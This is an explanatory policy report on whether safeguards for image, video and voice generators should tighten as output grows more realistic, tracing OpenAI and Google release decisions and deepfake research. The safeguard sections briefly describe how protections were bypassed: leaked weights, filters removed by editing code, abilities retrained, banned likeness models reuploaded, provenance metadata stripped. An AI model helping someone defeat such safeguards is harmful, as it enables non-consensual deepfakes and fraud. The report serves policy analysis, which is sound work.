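# Should safeguards on generative media models become stricter as their output becomes more realistic?

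## What is being scaled, and with which safeguards?

Generative media models are AI systems that make pictures, speech or video from a typed description, a photograph or a recording. People use them for films, advertising and jokes, and for fraud and fake sexual images of real people. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes a January 2024 phone call in which a fake of President Biden's voice told an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the fake for $150, using a cloning service that costs as little as $5 a month.

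Developers therefore release these models with safeguards, meaning any measures that limit misuse, and many hold that the safeguards should grow with the technology. The claim at issue is that a model should have stricter safeguards if its output is more realistic, more controllable or in a richer modality. OpenAI gave a similar reason in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), where it said it had tightened its policies for its video app Sora 2 because of "greater realism and the addition of motion and audio". A rule that makes safeguards stricter as models become more capable is a capability-proportional control. Any such rule needs a trigger, the measured property or event that makes the stricter safeguard apply.

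### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than realistic AI video. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and expected larger versions to write more reliably. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million one in August and the full 1.5-billion one in November, and studied the risks between releases. Its staff found some talk of misuse on public forums but very little sign of attempts. Meanwhile, students had replicated GPT-2 and one group had published a similar model, so holding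 back the largest version protected less and less.

Parameter count was a convenient trigger for GPT-2's safeguards because anyone can check it, but it was only a proxy for how convincing the text was. Researchers at Cornell University tested people's responses to the text and found that larger versions of the model brought diminishing gains in fooling readers.

Irene Solaiman, the report's first author, later moved to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and turned the choice between "open" and "closed" into a scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sets out six levels:

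1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases it in steps, as with GPT-2.
3. Hosted: the developer runs the model and users reach it through a simple interface.
4. Cloud or API: outside programs can send it requests, which the developer can still track.
5. Downloadable: users run the model on their own machines.
6. Fully open: the training data and code are public too.

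Moving down the list makes outside audits easier and misuse harder to control. Solaiman also expected the potential for harmful use to grow as output quality improved across modalities, an early version of the claim this report examines. But there was no standard way to compare capability between modalities, and Solaiman's timeline of releases treats text, image and audio systems alike. A follow-up, *Beyond Release* (2025), adds that even when a model is available, people need the resources and skill to use it. A release policy therefore must decide who may use a model, with which features and under which safeguards.

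### Realism, controllability and modality

Realism is how hard it is for a person to tell the output from a genuine recording or photograph, and it can be measured. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, collected judgements from 50,444 people on 450 generated images and 149 real photographs. They scored an image as more photorealistic when viewers were less accurate at sorting it as real or generated. This method avoids relying on people's opinions of whether a picture "looks photorealistic".

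Their results complicate any rule based on a model's realism. People's accuracy depended on how complicated the scene was, what flaws the image contained, how long they could look, and whether a human had hand-picked the image. The team generated more than 3,000 images and kept those that did not look fake at first glance, much as a forger would. A single model therefore has many realism scores, and anyone setting a threshold must first choose the scene, the viewing time and the amount of hand-picking.

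Controllability is how precisely a user can determine what appears in the output, above all whose face or voice it is. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) calls it "steerability". *Controllable Video Generation* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 246 papers and observes that text alone is often too imprecise. Engineers therefore add other inputs: a pose for the body, a path for the camera, a soundtrack, or a reference image of a person. These inputs carry different risks. Exact control of the camera gives the user much more control without threatening anyone, but a reference photo can introduce a likeness, meaning a real person's recognisable face, body or voice. A text prompt can do so too, if the person is famous enough for the model to have learned the face along with the name.

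Even within likeness, face and voice can be controlled separately. *MMControl* (2026) presents a research model for video with sound that has a weight for each. Setting the visual weight, γ_v, to 1 makes the face follow a reference image but does not constrain the voice. Setting the audio weight, γ_a, to 1 makes the speech follow a reference recording.

Modality is the kind of output: text, still image, speech, video, or video with sound. Video with sound is richer than a still image in that it has more channels.

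The three properties often rise together. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) advertised all three: more realism, more control, and dialogue and sound effects synchronized with the picture. But one property can occur without another. A crude cartoon of a named senator is controllable but not realistic, while a flawless photograph of a woman who does not exist is realistic but gives its maker no control over any real person's likeness. The properties can also be separated in speech. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* used both generic AI voices that copy nobody and clones of particular speakers in its experiments.

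In a recurring contest for voice conversion, which makes one speaker sound like another, naturalness and resemblance to the target speaker have improved at different rates. According to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023), the best system of 2016 scored 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness, and raters judged 70% of its samples to be the target speaker. In 2018 the figures were 4.1 and 80%. By 2020 the best naturalness scores were still around 4.0, while the ratings for speaker identity were nearly perfect.

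Barrington and colleagues tested commercial voice clones of 220 people. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener answered "same" on only 11% of trials, so listeners were not simply giving that answer every time. A separate group, asked whether single clips were real or AI-generated, identified the clones about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

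A richer modality doesn't guarantee more realism either. Barrington and colleagues review earlier research in which people did no better than chance on AI-generated head shots, but in one large experiment were right about fabricated political speeches at least 80% of the time. People in that experiment were less accurate with the sound alone than with the full video, so the images helped them detect the fakes. Other studies of talking faces found accuracy barely above chance, and video models have improved since, so fake video could well be harder to detect than fake head shots now.

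### Three products

Three invented products help to keep the properties apart.

- Product A makes cartoon images from text and takes no uploads.
- Product B makes photorealistic video with sound from text and takes no uploads.
- Product C takes one photo and 15 seconds of speech from any person and returns a video of that person talking.

B is far ahead of A on realism and modality. They offer about the same control over likeness, because each can at most depict people whose names and faces were in its training data, mostly public figures. C can depict anyone who has ever posted a photo and a voice message, though its clips need not look better than B's. If safeguards should follow realism, B needs stricter ones than A, and C's place depends on how realistic its clips are. If they should follow control over likeness, C needs the strictest safeguards regardless of realism.

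C is plausible because voice cloning from a few seconds of audio existed by 2023, and *MMControl* already combines a reference face with a reference voice.

### The safeguards, in the order in which they act

"Stricter" can mean tightening any of eight things.

The first safeguard is *training data filtering*, in which the developer removes material such as sexual images before training so that the model never learns to make it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports three searches for sexual content on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models and their output. The searches returned at least 179,345 hits for Stable Diffusion 1.x, which was trained on weakly filtered web data, and 128 for the filtered 2.x. The paper acknowledges that other design changes and the community's tastes may explain part of the gap. A determined user can also train the missing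 ability back in.

The developer can also *withhold features*. For example, the model may be able to animate an uploaded face, but the product has no upload button. Product B could run the same model as product C, without the upload button. This works when the developer hosts the model because, as Solaiman points out, users of a hosted system can generally do only what the interface allows.

*Restricted access* limits who can use a model, for example to invited testers, paying customers, or people who have verified their identity. OpenAI required a verified email address and a statement of intended use for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator. Such restrictions can fail. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but 12 days later someone leaked the weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run a model.

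A *consent check* is meant to show that a person has agreed to the use of their likeness. It can be anything from a ticked box to a live recording. In Sora, which OpenAI closed in April 2026, users could turn themselves into "characters", choose who else could use those characters, withdraw that permission, and delete videos they appeared in. A consent check is the most important safeguard for product C, but it does not apply to the imaginary people in product B's videos.

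*Prompt and output filters* act when someone uses the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes three checks. A language model checks the request against policy. A second model examines the prompt together with any uploaded image, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Filters should be judged by recall, the share of violating outputs they catch. When OpenAI tested one of its two new image models with prompts designed to provoke violations, the safeguards blocked 21.9% of requests, 1.09% produced unsafe pictures that got through, and the rest produced harmless images. Recall was therefore about 95%, or less if some of the blocked requests would have produced harmless images anyway.

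*Provenance signals* mark a file as AI-made so that other people can find out later, but they do not prevent anyone from making it. They therefore matter most when people cannot tell by looking that a file is AI-made, and a cartoon from product A hardly needs one.

One kind is signed metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the standard for it. The software that makes the file attaches a record called a Content Credential, which contains assertions (statements such as "created" or "edited"), a claim that lists them, and a digital signature over the claim. One compulsory assertion holds a hash, a short code computed from the file's content. If someone alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the recorded one, and if someone alters the record, the signature is no longer valid. The viewer's software also checks whether the signer's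 certificate traces back to C2PA's trust list, as a browser does for a secure website. A valid credential shows who signed it and that nobody has tampered with the file since, but C2PA (2025) stresses that it does not show that the signer told the truth.

The record is stored alongside the picture, however, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and uploading or converting the file can destroy it. An embedded watermark is part of the pixels or sound. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. A neural network called an encoder changes the image too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder later looks for the change. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can be used with any generator. The watermark can also carry a short message, such as which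 model made the picture. A watermark that survives heavier cropping and compression, or carries a longer message, is harder to keep invisible. Developers must also choose the decoder's threshold, and the paper's comparison with rival systems uses one set to flag one unmarked image in a thousand by mistake.

The two methods work together. OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to its images in 2024 and added SynthID watermarks in May 2026. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) argues that metadata carries more detail and a watermark lasts longer. Under the C2PA specification, a watermark can also point to a stored copy of the record, so software can recover the record after someone strips the original. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to its checking service, lists both signals for images but only SynthID for audio. If the check finds nothing,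 that doesn't prove a photograph is genuine, since the watermark may have degraded or another company's model may have made the file.

*Account monitoring* tracks a user's activity over time, whereas a filter judges a single request. Monitoring requires user accounts and a model that runs on the developer's servers. OpenAI, for example, uses automated and human review to find people who use its image tool for biological misuse, and suspends some of them.

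*Takedown* comes last, once the output is in circulation. Sora's users could report any video. Platforms can also remove models. In May 2025 Civitai banned models built to imitate real people, and users responded by saving more than 5,000 of them and reuploading them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to press reports that Kamachee and colleagues cite.

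Most of these eight measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer suspend accounts or withhold features, and users can remove a filter by editing the code that runs the model, as Stable Diffusion users did. Filtering the training data still helps, because users then have to supply new data and retrain the model before misusing it.

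## How have developers restricted image, video and voice models as they improved?

OpenAI and Google run the models discussed here on their own servers, so they could use all eight safeguards and tighten or relax each one at every release. Sometimes a better model arrived with tighter rules than the last. At other times, OpenAI dropped a restriction in the same release that made the output more realistic, and explained why it thought this was right.

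Developers can strengthen safeguards by forbidding more or by catching more of what they already forbid. Suppose a filter improves so that it catches 95% of violating images instead of 90%. Half as many now get through, even though the rules haven't changed. If each fake has also become twice as damaging because it looks more real, and people try to make them as often as before, the total harm stays the same. A developer can therefore keep up with realism without changing its rules, but only if its filters improve fast enough.

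### Images

DALL·E 3, the text-to-image model OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2023, followed prompts more closely than DALL·E 2 and produced better-looking pictures. Early versions could reliably depict public figures, sometimes even when the prompt named nobody and only asked for "a famous pop-star". In an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI counted about 3,500 images of public figures.

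OpenAI decided to block all images of public figures in DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes four layers of safeguards. ChatGPT refused some requests, and a blocklist caught specific names. ChatGPT rewrote other prompts before the image model received them, so that Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became "a political leader" doing the same. Finally, a classifier checked the finished picture and removed it if it showed a public figure. About 0.7% of 500 difficult test prompts still produced an image of a public figure.

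OpenAI's reasons were misinformation, consent and misrepresentation. It blocked pictures based on whose likeness the user wanted, regardless of how realistic the picture would be. When one test prompt asked for LeBron James as a jockey in a "masterful digital painting", ChatGPT removed his name, even though nobody would mistake the painting for a photograph.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent training images and added narrower ones for graphic sexual and hateful material. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the model against generating women.

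OpenAI had seen no large-scale use of DALL·E 2 for misinformation, but it warned that some of its concerns "may hit inflection points" as photorealism improved. It was working on ways to flag photorealistic images for review.

Photorealism improved greatly when OpenAI launched 4o image generation in ChatGPT on March 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists three new capabilities: altering a photograph given as input, producing images that look like photographs, and following detailed instructions, including instructions for text inside the image. OpenAI warned that without safeguards, people could create or alter photographs in ways that harmed those shown in them.

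Yet in this release OpenAI ended the block on public figures. Users could now ask by name for a picture of any famous adult who hadn't opted out. Public figures got the same protections as an ordinary adult in an uploaded photo, including filters for erotic, violent and hateful content. OpenAI's launch post, as quoted in *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, promised "particularly robust safeguards around nudity and graphic violence" for images of real people. OpenAI called the new policy on public figures "more fine-grained", while Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, called it "much more permissive". It was plainly a looser rule than the old one, even though the model was more realistic.

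*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) gave the fullest account of why OpenAI moved away from blanket refusals. To block public figures, OpenAI's staff had to judge who was important enough to count as one. Jang, who led the company's work on model behavior, preferred to let people decide for themselves through the opt-out list. Jang also thought that broad bans had drawbacks that were easy to miss. Staff would ask whether better memes were worth having if the same memes could hurt people, and Jang came to see this as unfair to ordinary uses because it weighed every small benefit against a hypothetical worst case. OpenAI also had less need of blanket refusals because it had gained more precise ways to block particular harms. Jang expected some people to conclude that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and thought this was unfair to the team's work.

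The Decoder, a news site, suggested that competition may have played a part, since xAI put fewer restrictions on image generation.

Only the technical reason addresses the worry about realism, since the others would apply equally to a model whose output was unrealistic. If filters can now distinguish a satirical picture from a harmful one, OpenAI can drop the blanket ban and lose little protection. But filtering works best for harms that are visible in the picture. A fake photograph of two politicians shaking hands isn't violent or erotic, and whether it deceives anyone depends on the caption and on where somebody posts it. OpenAI conceded something close to this about bullying, where only the target may understand why an image is cruel. An opt-out also protects only people who know about it.

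The same release also included stricter rules, some of which applied only to photorealistic images. OpenAI did not allow users to edit photorealistic images of children. To enforce this, it built a classifier that sorted every uploaded image into one of three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. OpenAI wanted the classifier to label an image "child" if it showed both an adult and a child, or if the person's age was unclear. The ban therefore did not cover cartoons of children. Similarly, OpenAI generally allowed violent scenes in art and fiction but tried to block photorealistic, graphic ones in certain contexts.

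These rules depend on how realistic a particular picture is, whereas the claim this report examines is about how realistic a model is. A picture-level rule doesn't require anyone to decide how realistic the model is overall, which is difficult for the reasons Kamali and colleagues found. It also doesn't restrict cartoons. But it can only work as well as the classifier that tells photographs from drawings.

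OpenAI relaxed other restrictions. The model could show hateful symbols in educational or neutral settings, and OpenAI described its approach to borderline violence and self-deprecating humor as more permissive than its DALL·E policies. OpenAI kept the rule it had introduced with DALL·E 3 of refusing to imitate the style of living artists.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed on April 21, 2026, after an intermediate version 1.5. It knew more about the world, handled dense text, and had a "thinking" mode that could search the web before drawing. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the first risk on the list is heightened realism, which could allow "more convincing deepfakes" of real people, places or events. The card then describes a safety system built on "the same foundations" as that of version 1.5, "with additional safeguards to address new risks". The additions and improvements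 were these:

- An invisible watermark joined the C2PA metadata that OpenAI already attached.
- OpenAI retrained the reasoning model that checks images against its policies. In March 2025 it had described this model as a check on finished pictures. It now checked the prompt and any uploaded images as well.
- OpenAI widened its monitoring, both live and after the fact, and ran several sets of tests for the riskier categories involving minors.
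- It began to judge its filters by whether an output would really do harm, instead of by whether the output matched an entry in a list of forbidden content.
- It wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images, since the model could now draw an accurate infographic.

The watermark is the only new measure that clearly addresses the risk of deepfakes, and it works only after the image has been made. The biological policy addresses the model's knowledge rather than the realism of its faces. Most of the other measures improve enforcement. OpenAI announced no new limit on who could use the model, whose face could appear or which photographs users could upload.

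ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, gave users more control by letting them change a photo's setting, style or composition while keeping more of the original details, and by letting them start from a sketch or template. OpenAI repeated its warning about heightened realism almost word for word, now using version 2.0 as the baseline, and again referred to the same foundations. Its list of "recent improvements" was also nearly identical to the one from April.

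OpenAI had added a check that examined the uploaded image and the prompt together for malicious edits. A photo of a colleague breaks no rule, and neither does a request to add handcuffs and a police car, but together they produce a fake arrest. The check fits the new capability well, because a model that preserves more of the original photo makes this kind of edit more convincing. Sora's filters already examined uploads and prompts in combination when OpenAI released it in December 2024.

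OpenAI also replaced the classifiers that first checked requests with a language model, and added Google's SynthID watermark to images made through ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and its API. These changes may have made the system better at catching violations. Fewer unsafe images reached users in OpenAI's own test, but the drop was not statistically significant.

OpenAI neither mentions the opt-out for public figures in its two 2026 cards nor announces a new rule for them, so the March 2025 policy presumably still holds. The period when realism improved most therefore began with a looser rule on real people and continued with better detection and labels.

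### Video

OpenAI was more careful with video from the start. It announced Sora in February 2024 and released it in December, after outside specialists and more than 300 early users, many of them artists, had tested it. Sora made clips of up to 20 seconds from text, and could animate a photograph or extend an existing video. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) lists the risks as misuse of people's likenesses and misleading or explicit videos.

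OpenAI placed Sora's heaviest restrictions on the feature that gave users the most control over likeness, the use of a real person's photo or video as a starting point. It called this feature "a vector of potential misuse", offered it only to a subset of users, whom it monitored closely, and did not let them upload images of minors. It also filtered uploaded images more strictly than text prompts. OpenAI barred anyone under 18 from using Sora, and its prompt-rewriting software removed the names of public figures, as it had for DALL·E 3.

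Because a video takes at least several seconds to generate, OpenAI was also able to run careful checks with a customized language model without making users wait longer.

Sora put a moving, visible watermark on its videos by default, but OpenAI let paying users download videos without it because artists in the early trial complained that it limited what they could do with the clips. The C2PA metadata remained, although it is easy to lose. OpenAI also concluded that artists needed more freedom on some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT users had, so it loosened Sora's rules to suit the professionals who would use it, regardless of the model's capabilities.

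Sora 2, released on September 30, 2025 with a social app, added synchronized sound, more accurate physics, sharper realism and more precise control. With this release, OpenAI tightened its likeness rules for all users. It launched the app by invitation and blocked all video uploads, as well as uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person. Users couldn't request a public figure by name. Real people could appear only if they had turned themselves into characters (originally called "cameos") and given permission.

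In the autumn of 2025, a ChatGPT user could make a still picture of a famous politician or edit a photo of a friend, but a Sora user could not turn either into a video. This is the clearest case of a developer applying stricter safeguards to more realistic output. OpenAI gave realism, motion and audio as its reasons for restricting video more than still images. Because Sora 2 differed from the image model in all three, the decision doesn't show which of them would have justified the stricter rules alone, or how strict a developer should be with video that is highly realistic but silent.

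When OpenAI added sound to Sora, it checked transcripts of the generated speech and blocked attempts to make music that imitated living artists or existing works. It also put visible watermarks on every video at launch, including those made by paying users, who could avoid watermarks with the first Sora.

OpenAI relaxed its age limit as Sora became more realistic. The first Sora was for adults only, whereas Sora 2 was open to teenagers. OpenAI replaced the ban with stricter filters for young users, parental controls, and limits on contact from adults.

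The ban on photographs of people lasted less than six months. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated March 23, allowed users to make videos from photos of family and friends if they attested that the people pictured had consented and that they had the right to upload the media. This was a much weaker consent check than the characters feature, which let a character's owner see every video that used it, including other people's drafts, and withdraw permission at any time. People in uploaded photos had no such controls and might never learn that a video existed.

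OpenAI compensated with filters that limited what users could make from these photos more strictly than what they could make with characters. The limits were stricter still if the photo showed a child or someone who looked young. The videos always carried a watermark when users shared them. For Sora videos in general, however, OpenAI weakened its promise from a visible watermark on all outputs in September 2025 to one on "many outputs" by March 2026.

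That month, OpenAI relaxed Sora's upload ban and accepted weaker evidence of consent, but it tightened the filters on the uploads it had just allowed. A stricter filter can stop someone from putting a cousin in an embarrassing scene, but it can't detect whether the cousin agreed to appear in a pleasant one. It therefore doesn't replace permission for anyone who regards the lack of consent as the injury.

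One day later, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, but it did not cite deepfakes as a reason. A spokesperson told Engadget that the company was ending the app and the API "as we focus and compute demand grows", and that the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) described OpenAI as short of processing power and wanting to concentrate on chips and business products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) also reported that the company was trying to simplify its product range. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that Sora cost $15 million a day and an executive who had called the costs "completely unsustainable". Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, added that Sora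 had reportedly fallen behind rival video models, and OpenAI dropped its plan to put video generation into ChatGPT.

The product ended on April 26, 2026, less than five weeks after OpenAI announced the rule on photographs, which was too short a time to learn much about whether attestation works. A shortage of computing power seems to have caused the closure, so although withdrawal is the most complete restriction a developer can impose, this one shouldn't count as evidence that OpenAI restricts its products more as they become more realistic.

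### Voice

Voice Engine is the best example of a developer restricting control over whose voice is copied without making the output less realistic, because OpenAI put the same model into several products with different limits. OpenAI first developed it in late 2022. The model was trained on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker was likely to make for a given text. It could copy a new voice from a 15-second sample and the text to read, without further training. It started with random noise and removed the noise step by step until the result resembled how that speaker would say the text.

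OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company made realistic speech available to the public but let only a small group of trusted partners copy other people's voices. In September 2023, OpenAI began using Voice Engine for ChatGPT's speech, with voices it had made with professional actors. In November, it opened the model to outside developers with six preset voices. The partners began testing voice copying privately in late 2023, and OpenAI previewed this work publicly in March 2024.

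OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) explains that the company only previewed its voice model because speech resembling real people carried serious risks, which were on people's minds in an election year. Partners with access had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They were not allowed to build tools for their own users to create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

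OpenAI also named two conditions for any broad release of such technology, by itself or anyone else. A service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and it should use a "no-go voice list" to detect and prevent voices too similar to those of prominent figures. Developers gave reasons for most of the decisions covered here, but for very few did they say what would have to change before they reversed them.

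GPT-4o, which could produce speech directly, raised the same problem. In June 2024 OpenAI said it would limit the model's general release to preset voices from professional actors, in keeping with its caution over Voice Engine. ConductAtlas's automated summary of the GPT-4o system card mentions a classifier that enforces this limit by checking the audio as it streams. Withholding a feature would not be enough, because a model that can produce any voice could in principle drift from the one it is supposed to use.

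OpenAI has since widened access in two ways. The first is harmless enough: OpenAI's *Text to speech*, a guide for developers, offers 13 built-in voices where there used to be six. The second is that some customers can now clone a voice. According to OpenAI's guide to custom voices, an organization must first contact the sales team and qualify. Then the process runs as follows:

1. The speaker records a set phrase, in one of several languages, which states that they own the voice and consent to its use. Any departure from the script makes the request fail.
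2. The customer uploads a separate sample of up to 60 seconds. The voice in it has to match the voice in the consent recording.
3. The service creates the voice and returns an identifier, which the customer can use to generate speech. An organization can create at most 20 voices in this way.

The recorded phrase largely meets OpenAI's first condition from 2024, because it ties the permission to the same voice as the sample. It is less clear whether the second condition was met, since the guide does not include a no-go list. Such a list would matter if someone got past the consent check, for instance by playing a clone of a politician's voice made with another company's tool.

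The consent phrase can also exclude patients who have lost their speech. In the 2024 preview, doctors at a hospital system in Rhode Island restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor. The patient had lost fluent speech, so the doctors used the soundtrack of a video recorded for a school project. People in that position may be unable to read a script aloud in the voice they want back, and a strict consent check excludes them unless the company makes an exception.

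OpenAI restricts invented voices less than cloned ones. Any API customer can describe a voice in words, such as a calm adult with an American accent and a mid-range pitch, and receive one that copies no particular recording. This requires no approval or consent phrase, and an organization can save up to 100 such voices. The rules forbid children's voices and requests to imitate a named person. OpenAI applies the stricter safeguard when a user supplies someone's recording, so the trigger is control over a person's likeness rather than how human the voice sounds.

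Google made much the same choice in May 2026 with Gemini Omni Flash, a model that accepts text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. Users can upload a video and edit it with typed instructions. The model can also change what people in a video say. Google DeepMind said in its *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) that it was restricting this ability "for now" while it worked out how to offer it safely.

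Google let Gemini Omni users change almost everything about a scene except what people said. *Introducing Gemini Omni* shows edits that turn a person's arm into a mirror and move a violinist to another place. Google seems to have judged that changing speech is more dangerous. A changed background may mislead people about where somebody was, but changed speech can make a person appear to say something they never said, and the real face and setting make it more believable.

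Google let Gemini Omni users create avatars that looked and sounded like themselves, but they first had to record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. If Google changes the numbers each time, this would stop someone from using another person's old interview or voicemail to make an avatar of them. Every Omni video also carries an invisible SynthID watermark. Google limited clips to ten seconds, which it described as a choice rather than a limit of the technology.

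Google has since expanded the model and relaxed part of the restriction on sound. In July 2026 it brought Omni to Vids, its video editor for office workers, where users could type an instruction to remove a siren from the background. Google (2026) at first barred users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Texas and Illinois from editing videos that AI hadn't made, although the model was equally capable there. Version 1.1 followed in August, with longer sequences and resolution up to 4K. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists text, images and video as inputs but not separate audio, and does not indicate that users can yet rewrite speech.

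### Changes at each release

The table compares each release with an earlier product, which the second column names in brackets. "Stricter" covers both new rules and better enforcement.

| Release | Capability gained (compared with) | Stricter | Looser | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Better image quality and closer match to prompts (DALL·E 2) | Layered block on public figures; refusal to copy living artists' styles | Broad filters on training images | |
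| 4o image generation, March 2025 | Photorealism; editing of photos (DALL·E 3) | Ban on edits to photorealistic children; reasoning model as a check on output | Public figures; hateful symbols in neutral settings; borderline violence | Refusal to copy living artists' styles |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Greater realism, knowledge and text (version 1.5) | Invisible watermark; wider monitoring; biological policy for images | | No announced change for real people |
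| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Greater realism and finer control over edits (version 2.0) | Joint check of photo and prompt; SynthID | | No announced change for real people |
| Sora, December 2024 | Motion (DALL·E 3) | Adults only; uploads of people for a subset of users | Some sensitive subjects, for artists; no visible watermark on paid downloads | Removal of public figures' names |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Sound, realism and control (Sora) | No uploads of photorealistic people; real people only as consenting characters; visible watermark on all videos | Minimum age | Block on public figures, except as characters |
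| Sora, March 2026 | None announced (Sora 2 at launch) | Stricter filters on photos of people than on characters | Photos of people after attestation; visible watermark on many videos instead of all | Block on public figures, except as characters |
| Voice Engine preview, March 2024 | Copies of real voices (preset voices, 2023) | Consent, disclosure and monitoring terms for partners | Custom voices for a few partners | Preset voices for everyone else |
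| GPT-4o voice, 2024 | Direct speech output (Voice Engine) | | | Preset voices only |
| OpenAI custom voices, current | Live conversation in a custom voice (Voice Engine preview) | Recorded consent phrase that must match the sample | Cloning for eligible customers; invented voices for all API customers | No cloning for the general public |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Video and speech editing (first release) | Speech editing withheld; avatars only of oneself; SynthID on every video | | |
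| Gemini Omni Flash, July–August 2026 | Longer sequences; 4K (May release) | Regional limits on editing real videos in Vids | Removal of background sounds in Vids | No sign of speech editing |

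## Does harm increase with realism, control and modality?

OpenAI restricted Sora 2 more than its image generator, citing realism, motion and audio. These features justify stricter limits only if they make a fake more harmful, which depends on the kind of harm. A scammer needs the victim to believe the fake for a few minutes, but sexual images of a classmate can hurt her even if everyone knows they are fake.

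Experts tend to expect richer media to pose a greater threat. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 54 experts rated the threat from each modality on a seven-point scale. Video came first overall at 6.19, followed by audio (5.91), images (5.74) and text (5.57). But the order changed with the subject. The experts rated text the most threatening for health and audio the most threatening for finance, though the averages for finance were too close to separate clearly. Experiments have only partly confirmed these expectations.

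### Belief and persuasion

A video can convince people that something happened without changing their minds about anything else. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) measured the two effects separately. The researchers tested a selection from 72 real clips, including political advertisements and popular YouTube videos about COVID-19, on each of 7,609 Americans. For each clip, they randomly assigned people to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing.

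People who watched a video were more likely than people who read the text to believe that the events had really occurred. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations (SD) in one study and 0.28 in the other, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Video's advantage on attitudes was only 0.08 and 0.11 SD, which would move the same person to about the 53rd or 54th percentile. The largest advantage that any clip had on attitudes was smaller than the smallest advantage that any clip had on belief.

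Because the clips were genuine, these results suggest the effect a flawless fake could have. Fakes at that time had flaws, and richer media gave people more chances to notice them. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated. In the first experiment, 501 participants who knew that half were fake correctly judged 57% of transcripts, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound. They relied more on how the politician spoke than on what he said.

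That protection weakens as fakes improve. In a later experiment, published in a 2024 revision of the paper, Groh and colleagues improved the fake videos with newer software and gave them two kinds of soundtrack. Viewers caught 83% of the fakes voiced by an actor but only 72% of those with synthetic speech modelled on the presidents' voices.

The effect of modality on harm therefore seems to depend on realism. While fakes have audible and visible flaws, sound and motion help people detect them. Once the flaws are gone, sound and motion should make fakes more convincing, because people find real video more believable than text. If so, a rule that tightens safeguards because of modality alone will be too strict on crude video, and the case for restricting video will get stronger as realism improves.

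Experiments with fakes have mostly found little or no advantage for video. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and found them about as credible as misinformation in text or audio.

The most direct evidence that realism matters comes from *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), for which Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to fake scandals about two Irish politicians using tools anyone could find online. They presented the stories to 443 people as text, audio or video. According to Hedrih's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (2025), 6% of those who read the text later "remembered" the invented event, compared with 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better video that the student made with a paid service. The step from text to an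 amateur fake had a similar effect on memory to the step from an amateur fake to a better one.

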